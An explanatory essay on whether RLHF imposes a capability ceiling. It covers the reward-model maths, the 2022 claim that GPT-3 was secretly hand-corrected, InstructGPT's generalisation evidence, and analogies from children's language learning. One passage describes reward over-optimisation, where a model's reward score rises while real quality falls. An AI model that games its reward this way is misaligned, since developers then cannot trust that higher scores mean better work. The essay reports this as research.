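# Does Learning from Human Feedback Have a Capability Ceiling in General-Purpose AI?

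## What is learning from human feedback, and what would count as a ceiling?

Learning from human feedback is a way of training AI models in which people judge a model's outputs and developers use those judgements to change the model. This happens after the model has already learned a great deal from text. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and developers of leading language models have used it in some form ever since. Researchers disagree about how capable it can make a model. Some expect progress to stop near the point where people can no longer tell a good answer from a better one. Others think the limits seen so far are faults of particular methods and that better methods will remove them.

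### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with pretraining. Developers run a very large collection of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever word or fragment of a word comes next. The resulting base model holds a lot of knowledge but only continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, also named Bush but stopped after two sentences.

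Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good answers to a range of prompts, though other AI models now write many of these answers, and the model learns to predict them as it learned to predict web pages. This teaches it to respond to a question instead of adding more questions. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single right answer. Most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

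The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), exploits that difference. People judge answers the model has produced, and the model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that would earn better judgements. The standard version follows the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). InstructGPT was built with about 40 contractors and rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts.

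### One prompt through RLHF

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), which has the same title as Lambert's book, uses a real example from a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. A person asks who the South African president is. One model names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source (answer A). Another answers "Jacob Zuma" (answer B). The person prefers A.

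A few people cannot sit beside the model and judge the huge number of answers it will produce in training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward r. The link between these numbers and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

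P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The difference r_B − r_A is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the formula gives a probability of 1/1.22, or 82%, that a person will prefer A. The person did prefer A, so the penalty for error is small, at minus the natural logarithm of 0.82, or 0.20. Had the person chosen B, the penalty would have been 1.70, and training would have made a much larger adjustment, moving the two rewards towards each other. Over thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the rewards to best predict what people chose.

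The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 82%. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons alone can show which of two answers is better but not whether either is good.

In the last step the language model produces answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to maximise

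average reward − β × (drift from the starting model).

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values. β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. The penalty is included because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a language model trained to maximize the reward model's scores without constraint may end up producing answers unlike any that people judged.

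For a given prompt, this objective has an exact solution, which Liu and his co-authors write out: the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). If only answers A and B are possible and the starting model gives A 20% of the time, then with β = 1 the reward gap of 1.5 multiplies the odds of A by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, and A's share rises to 53%. With β halved, its share rises to 83% instead. An answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real language models give no answer a probability of exactly zero, but many answers are so unlikely that the model will never produce them in any practical number of attempts, and trial and error can only reinforce what the model has tried.

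Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers. They can also skip the separate reward model with direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that uses the solution above to train the language model directly on the comparisons. This method still assumes that one number per answer can represent what people prefer.

### Which signals count as human feedback

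Human feedback means any human judgement of a model's output that developers use to train the model. Comparisons are the most common kind of judgement in RLHF, but people can respond to outputs in other ways. Much of the signal in training today does not come from people.

| Signal | What it consists of | Human feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An answer that a person writes from scratch | No: it comes from a person but judges no output |
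| Correction | A better version of the model's answer, or a statement of what was wrong with it | Yes |
| Preference comparison | A choice of the better of two or more answers | Yes |
| Score | A number, or a thumbs up or down, for one answer | Yes |
| Written comment | Remarks on an answer, in words | Yes, and also a correction if it identifies a fault |
| AI feedback | A judgement by an AI model, usually following written human instructions | No |
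| Verifiable reward | The result of an automatic check, such as a unit test, a known answer or a proof checker | No |
| Grounded reward | A signal from what an action caused in the world | Only when a person reports the effect |

The richer forms are harder to use. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice of the preferred answer before training the reward model. Written comments need an extra step to become training data. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the model rewrites its answer based on a person's comment, a scoring function picks the rewrite that best reflects the comment, and the model then trains on the chosen rewrites. This works only if the model can use the comment. In a simple test where models were told to remove offensive words from a sentence, the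 smallest version of GPT-3 succeeded 1% of the time and the largest 38.5%.

In AI feedback, a model compares the answers instead of a person. Humans still write the principles that the judging model applies, but they no longer look at the outputs. Depending on the judging model, this may escape the limits of human judgement, or it may copy them and add errors of its own.

Some human feedback is also a grounded reward, meaning one based on an action's results. The term comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which contrasts such rewards with "human prejudgement", an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its results. A cook who rates a model's recipe after only reading it is prejudging, while a person who bakes the cake and reports that it tasted good is supplying a grounded reward. The argument against prejudgement does not apply to the second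 person's report, so evidence against expert ratings is not yet evidence against all human feedback.

These distinctions also affect how to interpret the evidence, because developers mix the signals. DeepSeek trained R1, a 2025 reasoning model, at large scale on problems with checkable answers, and a later stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models of human preference. Improvement in such a model does not by itself show whether human feedback can raise a model's abilities without limit.

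### What a ceiling is, and why slowness is not one

A capability ceiling is a level of performance that a model would not exceed even with more feedback of the same kind and more computing power. If a model stops improving with students as judges but improves again when specialists replace them, it had still reached a ceiling, but one specific to the students' feedback.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the idea a mathematical form. They describe a model's pass rate R after an amount of computation C as

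R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the level that the curve approaches but never passes. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs. Only A is a ceiling. The other two describe speed, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, remarks that researchers frequently confuse raising the ceiling with getting there faster.

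An invented example shows how easily that happens. Two methods start from a pass rate of 20%, with B = 1. The quick method has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 1,000 hours of computation, while the slow method has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint of 10,000 hours. After 9,000 hours, the quick method has reached 56% and the slow one 48%, so someone comparing them at that point would drop the slow one. After 90,000 hours, the quick method is just below 60% and the slow one has reached 74%.

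Khatri and colleagues saw something like this in practice. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on such experiments, and found that some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more. They also raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, without changing the problems or what counted as a right answer. So a plateau may be due to an engineering flaw that nobody has spotted yet.

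These numbers come from experiments on maths problems with verifiable rewards, so they aren't direct evidence about learning from human feedback. Fitting an S-shaped curve also always produces a ceiling, because the curve has to flatten somewhere, and that ceiling may just be the test's maximum score. The fits are credible because they predicted well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one long run closely matched the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

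Cost can limit progress without imposing a ceiling. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. If every tenfold increase in such data added two points to a score, nobody could afford many increases, but there would be no ceiling below the maximum score. A company deciding what to buy may not care about this distinction, but it matters a good deal for forecasts because costs fall and budgets grow.

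### Where a ceiling could come from

In the best-known argument for a ceiling, Silver and Sutton write that relying on human prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because a model cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. This ceiling depends on what people can recognise, which may be well above what they can produce. Not every human error creates a ceiling. The contractors who judged answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If such disagreement is random, collecting more judgements will average it out, but it will not remove an error that all the judges share.

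Even with faultless judges, the learned reward could be wrong, because the reward model is trained on a limited sample of answers and has to extrapolate to the rest. The AI model is then trained to produce whatever scores highest, which favours answers that the reward model overrates, and the score can go on rising while real quality falls (over-optimisation). Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not prevent this, because training moves the AI model away from the ordinary answers on which that accuracy was measured. Fresh comparisons on the new answers might fix the problem, and if they do, the ceiling was a limit of the old reward model and not of human feedback in general.

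Each judgement also carries little information. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, a single yes or no, and gives no reason. On its own, this only makes learning slow, which, as noted above, is not a ceiling. It would become a ceiling if no number of comparisons could teach some lessons. A plausible case is two wrong answers that contain the same mistake. A person can pick the clearer one, but that choice doesn't identify the mistake, while a correction could.

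Finally, the base model itself may set the limit. If reinforcement learning only makes the model's existing answers more frequent, then feedback can only bring out what pretraining put there, and better judges or a better reward model will not raise the ceiling. Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, which a team can make much faster during a season without replacing the chassis. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, raised a small model's average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by changing only the training that follows pretraining. But Lambert doubts that the comparison fits the most compute-intensive recent training, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computation.

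A plateau looks the same whatever its cause. To identify the cause, an experimenter has to change one factor, such as the judges or the base model, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the plateau moves.

### Human level in one field

A ceiling need not be at human level, and a general-purpose system that passes human level in one field may still have a ceiling in others. Reinforcement learning programs matched or beat the best human players at backgammon, Go, chess and poker years ago. But Silver and Sutton, both enthusiasts for reinforcement learning, concede that those programs did not progress from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems.

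Training a general-purpose model does not remove the difficulty. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve its performance in every other field. The rewards were again verifiable, so the result suggests that gains in one field may not transfer to others, but it does not measure the effect of human feedback.

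Any claim about a ceiling therefore needs to specify a field and a kind of feedback. A system could have no ceiling within reach in formal mathematics, where a proof checker checks each proof in seconds, but still have one in foreign policy advice, where results take years to appear and people dispute their causes.

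## Did human corrections explain the improvement of GPT-3?

In March 2022 Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College in California, claimed that OpenAI was secretly paying people to correct its language model's answers. He was wrong and said so within days. But the dispute raised a question that matters for any capability ceiling: does human input improve only the answers people have checked, or also answers nobody has checked?

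### Better answers overnight

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters. At the start of 2022, Smith tried it on odd common-sense questions. He asked four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed, and got two versions of yes, one no, and "That depends. Do you have a TV?" When he asked who the president of the United States was, one answer was "Lincoln."

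He tested GPT-3 again on 18 March and described the results in *The AI Illusion*, an article for the website Mind Matters. GPT-3 now gave the same sensible warning both times he asked the staircase question, so he made up new questions. It answered that a banana is easier to catch than an angry cat because bananas are smaller than cats, and that a box is also easier to catch because boxes are larger. It said there was "no definitive answer" to whether a campfire should be started with a match or a bat. The next day, its answers mentioned the cat's agility and the fact that a box stays still, and it chose the match for the campfire.

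Smith read in OpenAI's description that about 40 contractors labelled the data used to fine-tune InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. He concluded that these people were finding the failures and hand-coding better answers. He compared GPT-3 to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, shared the claim on his blog, under a title about an "army of humans" fixing bad answers.

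The suspicion had some basis. Smith typed his questions into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and Ouyang and colleagues confirm that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on prompts that customers had entered there. He also had evidence besides the timing. When he changed the campfire question on 19 March and asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, GPT-3 went back to "no definitive answer", as one would expect if somebody had corrected only the answer to the original question.

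### Two versions of the model

Some of Gelman's readers attributed the improvement to chance. A language model draws each word at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. One reader repeated the campfire question and got "A match." on one try and advice that either a match or a bat would do on another. A hand-written answer would presumably have been the same every time. But Smith reasonably replied that several of his questions had repeatedly produced one answer on 18 March and consistently produced a different one on 19 March, which is hard to explain by chance.

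A commenter then tried Smith's questions on two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. He set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero, so that each version always output the most likely word and the results could be repeated. The older version's answers matched those of 18 March, and the newer version's matched those of 19 March. Smith had apparently used one model on the first day and another on the second, though nobody established how the switch happened.

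The dates make hand-correction very unlikely. OpenAI announced text-davinci-002 together with new editing features, and *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, a forum post, dates that release to 15 March. This was three days before Smith thought of the question about the cat and the banana, so nobody could have trained the model on corrections to that question unless OpenAI later replaced it quietly under the same name.

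OpenAI also denied the claim, and a spokesperson told Katyanna Quach of *The Register* that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith posted Quach's findings under Gelman's article with the words "I was mistaken", though the overnight change still puzzled him. Gelman changed the article's title and added a correction.

Smith's own comments also give evidence against patching. He had asked GPT-3 whether to use random numbers to grade his students. Its answer was evasive on 18 March, a plain no on 19 March, and evasive again by 28 March, with a remark that no one answer "fits all situations". This last answer was worse than the plain no, although Smith called it more sophisticated. If somebody had corrected the answer by hand, it should have stayed corrected.

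The idea of hidden humans persisted after the retraction. In April, Mind Matters' *Soylent AI is…people!* (2022) reported a conversation in which GPT-3, asked whether AI or humans were answering, replied that humans were. The article treated this as a confession and concluded that whenever an AI system exhibits understanding, a human somewhere in the system is providing it. But a model trained to continue text plausibly will often go along with a leading question. In the same conversation, GPT-3 agreed that it had lied and had contradicted itself on purpose.

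### What people had contributed

Smith had seen two improvements, one between January and 18 March and one overnight, and they probably had different causes. On 27 January, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT models were now the default for its customers. Smith's first tests came before that date and almost certainly used plain GPT-3. Human input therefore more plausibly explains the first improvement, the better staircase answer of 18 March, than the overnight one.

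The overnight improvement is harder to attribute to human corrections. In the forum thread *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, OpenAI confirmed that text-davinci-002 was trained on additional data, some of it as recent as June 2021, and the company later classed the model as GPT-3.5. Because both the underlying model and the fine-tuning may have changed, we cannot tell from Smith's questions how much each contributed.

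The human input also did not include corrections, in the sense of people rewriting the model's bad answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote answers from scratch and ranked answers the model had produced. OpenAI later disclosed that it had used a simpler method for the two versions Smith used, which was more supervised training on human-written answers and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

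### Patches or habits

The factual dispute reflected a deeper disagreement about what any such training can achieve. Smith expected the labellers to correct the model's answers to his latest questions by the next day, but thought it would make no difference because the model still did not understand the world. On this view, each correction fixes the answer to only one question. A list of 1,000 nouns yields 499,500 pairs for questions of the form "Is it easier to catch X or Y?", and a team correcting 1,000 a day would need well over a year to cover them all. If human feedback works like this, it has a low ceiling, since it does not improve the base model's performance on anything new. Smith's concession about the contractors did not change his view of fine-tuning, which he repeated in Mind Matters' *Let's Take the "I" Out of AI* (2023), and Mind Matters (2025) still called such repairs a "Band-Aid".

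The rival view is that a limited number of judgements can change how a model behaves on questions nobody judged. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, explained in the comments under Gelman's article how that could happen. He suggested thinking of GPT-3 as a giant ensemble of hypotheses about what kind of text it is continuing. A question about stairs might come from a safety leaflet, a joke or a bad forum post, and each hypothesis leads to a different answer. The model's answer follows one hypothesis, but others are almost as likely, and a little training is enough to make a better one the most likely. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt had the same effect, but they had to be included for each use, whereas fine-tuning makes the change lasting. Gwern argued that because the training mostly reranks what the model already contains, a small dataset need not lead it to memorise particular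 answers.

The RLHF formula given earlier can be used to estimate the size of the effect. One of Smith's four staircase answers in January was a clear no, so suppose the chance of a sensible answer was 25%. If sensible answers get a reward 3 points higher than the others, then with β = 1 training multiplies their odds by exp(3), or about 20, which raises their probability to 87%. A reward model that has learned to score sensible answers higher in general will raise their odds by the same factor on questions that no labeller has seen. But if a sensible answer starts with a probability of one in a million, the same factor raises it only to about one in 50,000. On Gwern's account, feedback generalises widely, but only to answers the model already had a reasonable chance of giving.

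OpenAI described its method similarly in its January announcement, writing that the process could be thought of as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining and so had a limited capacity to teach anything new. This is an inference from the amount of training, not a measurement. Separate experiments address whether feedback can also create abilities.

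### What would tell them apart

Smith's box-or-match question looks like the right kind of test, because it is one step away from a question the model had got right. Another reader similarly varied one of Smith's questions about sour milk in grape juice. When sour cream replaced the milk, the model still gave a flat no. When wine replaced the grape juice, it said there was "no definitive answer", and the reader concluded that the fix had not generalised. But a model that generalises imperfectly will also fail on some neighbouring questions, so one success and one failure fit either view.

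The average change on questions nobody corrected would show whether the corrections fixed only specific answers or improved the model more broadly. Suppose a model answers 40% of 200 questions correctly, and people correct its answers to a randomly chosen half. After training, it gets 90% of that half right. If it still gets 40% of the other half, the corrections helped only with the questions they addressed. If it now gets 75%, then 35 of the 50 points gained have carried over. A second copy of the model, trained for as long on unrelated material, would show whether any extra training has this effect. The uncorrected questions would also need to be more than rewordings of the corrected ones, since language models handle rewordings easily. After a correction about cats and bananas, a question about a furious cat and a banana would prove little. It would be better to ask whether a rolling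 orange or a parked trolley is harder to stop.

Test questions should also be unpublished. Once a list of failures is public, it may end up in training data, and a later model's success on it then can't show whether the model improved generally or was only patched for those examples. Scott Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* observed that later models soon fixed most of the failures that the psychologist Gary Marcus had listed for earlier versions of GPT. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but on whether InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 he would say only "maybe (but maybe not)".

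### The evidence from InstructGPT

Nobody ran that experiment on Smith's questions, but the InstructGPT study came fairly close. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts. For each of the 33,000 prompts in the ranking stage, they ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. In the last stage, the model was trained on 31,000 more prompts without human labels.

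Ouyang and colleagues then tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Memorised corrections could have produced that margin only if the new customers were mostly repeating the old customers' questions, and the team had filtered out prompts that shared a long opening. The feedback also improved on training with written examples alone, since InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with a GPT-3 fine-tuned only on answers the contractors had written.

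The best-known result is that labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The small model had learned to do what the prompt asked, which counts for a lot in the open-ended writing and idea generation that most prompts requested, but it had not overtaken GPT-3 in knowledge. On several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, RLHF made the models worse. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training, but the models still trailed GPT-3 on some of these tests.

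The labellers who judged the outputs might have taught the model only their own tastes. To check, the team hired new labellers who had produced no training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. There was little room to do better, since the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. These results are good evidence of generalisation across people but weaker evidence of generalisation across subjects, because the new labellers came from the same two suppliers and judged the same sort of prompt.

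The evidence is thinner for subjects that were rare in the training data. More than 96% of the data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often the skill carried over. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to prompts in other languages. In another example, which fits Gwern's account particularly well, InstructGPT explained the purpose of a list in a short program, though not quite correctly, while GPT-3 returned multiple-choice options. But GPT-3 gave an answer to that question about half the time, so the training mainly changed how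 reliably the model answered.

Results from prompting also support him. When the researchers added well-chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt, without further training, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. Prompting alone could therefore achieve part of what feedback did. The remaining gap could reflect new ability or existing ability that the examples failed to bring out.

The range of training cases also mattered. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two large collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Most of the academic tasks, such as classification, had answers that a computer can mark, and customers seldom wanted them. A million of these examples generalised less well to customers' requests than tens of thousands of prompts that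 resembled those requests. This partly supports the sceptics, since it means feedback has to resemble the intended use to some degree.

### Errors that spread and errors that stayed

InstructGPT's remaining mistakes are more informative than its successes. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they thought the reward model had picked this up and the habit had spread to questions with an obvious answer. Smith, who had noticed the same vagueness in March, called such replies "generic blah answers" and took them for placeholders that alerted the labellers to a gap. The researchers' explanation is more convincing. If it is right, the vagueness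 is evidence against patching, because a patch would affect only the questions it was written for, and this habit spread to others.

InstructGPT handled questions with a false premise badly. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including one about helping the brain out of its altered state. The researchers thought this happened because few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little to generalise from. The patch view is closer to the truth here, because labellers had rewarded truthfulness on thousands of other prompts and it did not carry over to a kind of question they had rarely seen. The researchers expected that deliberately collecting such questions would greatly reduce the fault. If so, people would need to cover each kind of mistake, which is far less work than covering each question, but someone would still have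 to notice each kind.

The 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues used automatic checks rather than human judgements, but they suggest that how far training generalises also depends on the model being trained. A figure measured on GPT-3 in 2022 may therefore not hold for its successors.

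## Do children learn by being corrected, and does the comparison hold for AI?

Research on how children learn to talk suggests that correction matters less than most parents would guess. People who expect human feedback to keep improving AI often point to children, who start with little knowledge and become competent adults after years of guidance. That comparison is useful only if guidance, particularly correction, is what makes children competent.

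### Turing's child machine

The idea of educating a machine goes back at least to the British mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) considers how to build a machine whose typed conversation a questioner could not tell from a person's. Turing estimated that the program would need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, even if they discarded nothing. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He guessed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so the starting program could be short. The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, then alter the design and try again.

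Turing proposed teaching a child machine partly through rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward. He tried this on a simple child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Reinforcement learning from human ratings works on the same principle.

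He did not believe that teaching could consist of this alone. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text and receiving a blow for every wrong guess. Suppose the child knows 1,000 words, the poem is 250 words long, and the context gives no clues. Ten yes-or-no questions can pick out one word in 1,000, so the poem takes about 2,500 questions, and about half of the answers will be blows. A child who can read gets the same information from the page in a couple of minutes.

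Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, and would then teach it mostly through those orders. The training of today's language models is similarly divided between pretraining and feedback.

His argument concerns how fast a pupil can learn, so it doesn't establish a ceiling. He comes closer to establishing one when he describes learning as a search for behaviour "which will satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". If the teacher's satisfaction is the only criterion, there is nothing left to search for once the teacher is satisfied.

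### What parents approve of

In *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech* (1970), the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon tested whether parents reward good grammar. They compared the sentences parents approved of with those they disapproved of in transcripts of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. Approval depended on whether the child had said something true. When Eve said of her mother "He a girl", her mother agreed. When Sarah said "There's the animal farmhouse", which is grammatical, her mother objected because the building was a lighthouse. Brown and Hanlon also found no sign that parents understood grammatical sentences better, which would have put some pressure on the children to speak correctly.

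Three families are a small sample, but the result counts against the idea that approval shapes children's grammar. As Brown remarked, parents reward truthfulness, yet children usually grow up to speak grammatically without being especially truthful.

Explicit correction may fail even when parents attempt it. In the 1960s the psychologist David McNeill reported an exchange in which a child said "Nobody don't like me" and the mother corrected this to "Nobody likes me". After eight rounds of this, the mother told the child to listen carefully and said it once more. The child replied, "Oh! Nobody don't likes me." According to *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, the theorist E. Mark Gold noticed that his own formal result conflicted with McNeill's finding that children learn mostly from correct examples and tend to ignore corrections.

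### Gold's theorem

Gold's result, published in 1967, concerns what anyone can learn from correct examples alone. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the assumptions:

- A language is a set of sentences, and the learner knows in advance which languages are possible.
- The learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from one of those languages. Every sentence in the language turns up at least once, in any order, and no incorrect sentence ever does.
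- After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. Any rule for guessing is allowed.
- The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is right and never changes. This must happen for every possible language and every order of sentences.

According to the theorem, no learner can succeed if the possible languages include both an endless series, in which each language adds new sentences to those of the one before, and a language that contains every sentence in the series.

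A toy example shows why. In language 1 the only sentence is "ha". Language 2 also has "ha ha", language 3 adds "ha ha ha", and so on. In the unlimited language, any number of "ha"s makes a sentence. A speaker trying to defeat the learner repeats "ha" until the learner guesses language 1, then mixes in "ha ha" until it guesses language 2, and continues this way. If the learner always follows, it changes its guess forever and never identifies the unlimited language, which is the language it is hearing. If the learner stops following at some stage, perhaps because it has jumped to the unlimited language, the speaker never adds a longer sentence and the learner remains wrong.

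If the true language is language 3, a learner who has guessed the unlimited language will never hear an example that contradicts that guess. More examples would not help, so learning from examples alone has a true ceiling here. One piece of negative evidence, meaning information that something is not a sentence, removes that ceiling. If somebody says that "ha ha ha ha" is wrong, the learner can rule out the unlimited language and every language above language 3.

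The theorem alone does not prove that children must have either corrections or an inborn grammar. Johnson shows that many writers have misread it. Even a complicated language is learnable if it is the only one the learner considers, because the learner can simply guess it. An endless collection of languages is also learnable if no two share a sentence. The theorem covers every learner, not only those with perfect memory or no biases. Whether it applies to children depends on whether the possible human languages form such a nested series, which the theorem does not establish.

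Gold's standard of success is also very strict. Few parents choose their sentences to mislead their children, and a child can speak well without identifying English exactly. Base models also learn to write grammatical English before anyone gives them feedback, even though their pretraining text, almost all written by people, seldom marks a sentence as wrong.

### Rephrasing, and learning without it

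After Brown and Hanlon, several studies found subtler differences in how parents respond to errors. Some parents, for example, repeat or rephrase an ungrammatical sentence more often than a grammatical one. In *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (1993), Marcus, the psychologist who later collected GPT's failures, argued that children could not rely on these differences. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably sure that it was ungrammatical.

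An invented example shows why these numbers are so large. Suppose parents rephrase 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones. Each rephrasing multiplies the odds that the sentence was wrong by 20/12, or about 1.7. But most replies are not rephrasings, and each of those multiplies the odds by 80/88, which lowers them slightly. A child who starts with even odds would need to repeat a wrong sentence about 180 times on average to reach odds of 99 to 1. If the rates were 60% and 10%, the child would need only about six repetitions.

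Marcus also objected that no type of reply reaches all children, at all ages, for all kinds of error. Some of the reported differences may not be feedback. Parents mostly speak grammatically, so when they repeat a child's words exactly, those words were usually grammatical already. He concluded that children must have some internal way to unlearn their mistakes.

Chouinard and Clark (2003) made a stronger case for correction in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*. They followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Parents often check what a child means by saying it in the usual form. If a child says "mouses", the parent may answer, "Yes, those are mice." Both versions mean the same thing, so the difference in wording shows the child where the error was. Parents reformulated errors significantly more often than they repeated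 correct sentences, and did so at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word endings, vocabulary and sentence structure.

The children also noticed the corrections. One of them, Abe, said "I want butter mine". His father offered to "put butter on it", and Abe's next sentence was "I need butter on it". Marcus's figure of 85 assumes that a parent's reply is only a clue that something may be wrong. A rephrasing also contains the better version, so a single one can teach a good deal. A correction has the same advantage over a preference comparison in AI training. Still, evidence from five children cannot answer Marcus's objection that such replies do not reach every child, and children may use corrections without needing them.

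Children can stop making an error that nobody has pointed out. Ramscar et al. (2013) argue that children learn when they expect one form and hear another. A child who expects "mouses" and keeps hearing "mice" gradually stops expecting "mouses". Their model also made the surprising prediction that practice with regular plurals such as "rats" would increase errors like "mouses" in younger children and reduce them in older ones. In their experiment, this practice increased such errors in four-year-olds and reduced them in six-year-olds, although nobody had corrected any of them.

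Learners can also infer what is not allowed from what they never hear. If a construction would normally appear once in 1,000 sentences, the chance of hearing 5,000 sentences without it is about 0.7%, so its absence suggests that it is not allowed. Hsu and Griffiths (2016) point out in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* that this inference is sound only if the sentences are a fair sample of the language. In their experiments, whether adults learning invented languages made the inference depended on how the task was presented.

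*One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022) answers Gold more directly. It describes a learner with no special knowledge of human language that picked up several key pieces of grammatical structure from fairly few example sentences. Pretraining likewise includes a sort of implicit correction, because raising the probability of the word that came next lowers the probability of all the other words.

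### The corrected child who generalises

During the 2022 dispute over whether people were patching GPT-3's answers, a commenter in the discussion *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human* compared the model to a young child. The child answers a question wrongly, a parent explains the right answer, and the next day the child gets it right. Nobody would call this a trick or claim that they had really been talking to the parent, since almost everything a young child knows comes from other people.

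Another commenter replied that children sometimes repeat their parents' political opinions without understanding them. A third added that we do not take this as proof that the children are "precocious politicians".

As with GPT-3, we can tell learning from parroting in children by asking questions on which nobody has corrected them, and developmental psychologists have done so. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a wug and asked what two of them were. About three-quarters of the preschoolers and nearly all the first-graders said "wugs", a word that no parent could have taught them. Children clearly generalise, but unevenly, since only about a third of them gave "tasses" as the plural of another invented word, "tass".

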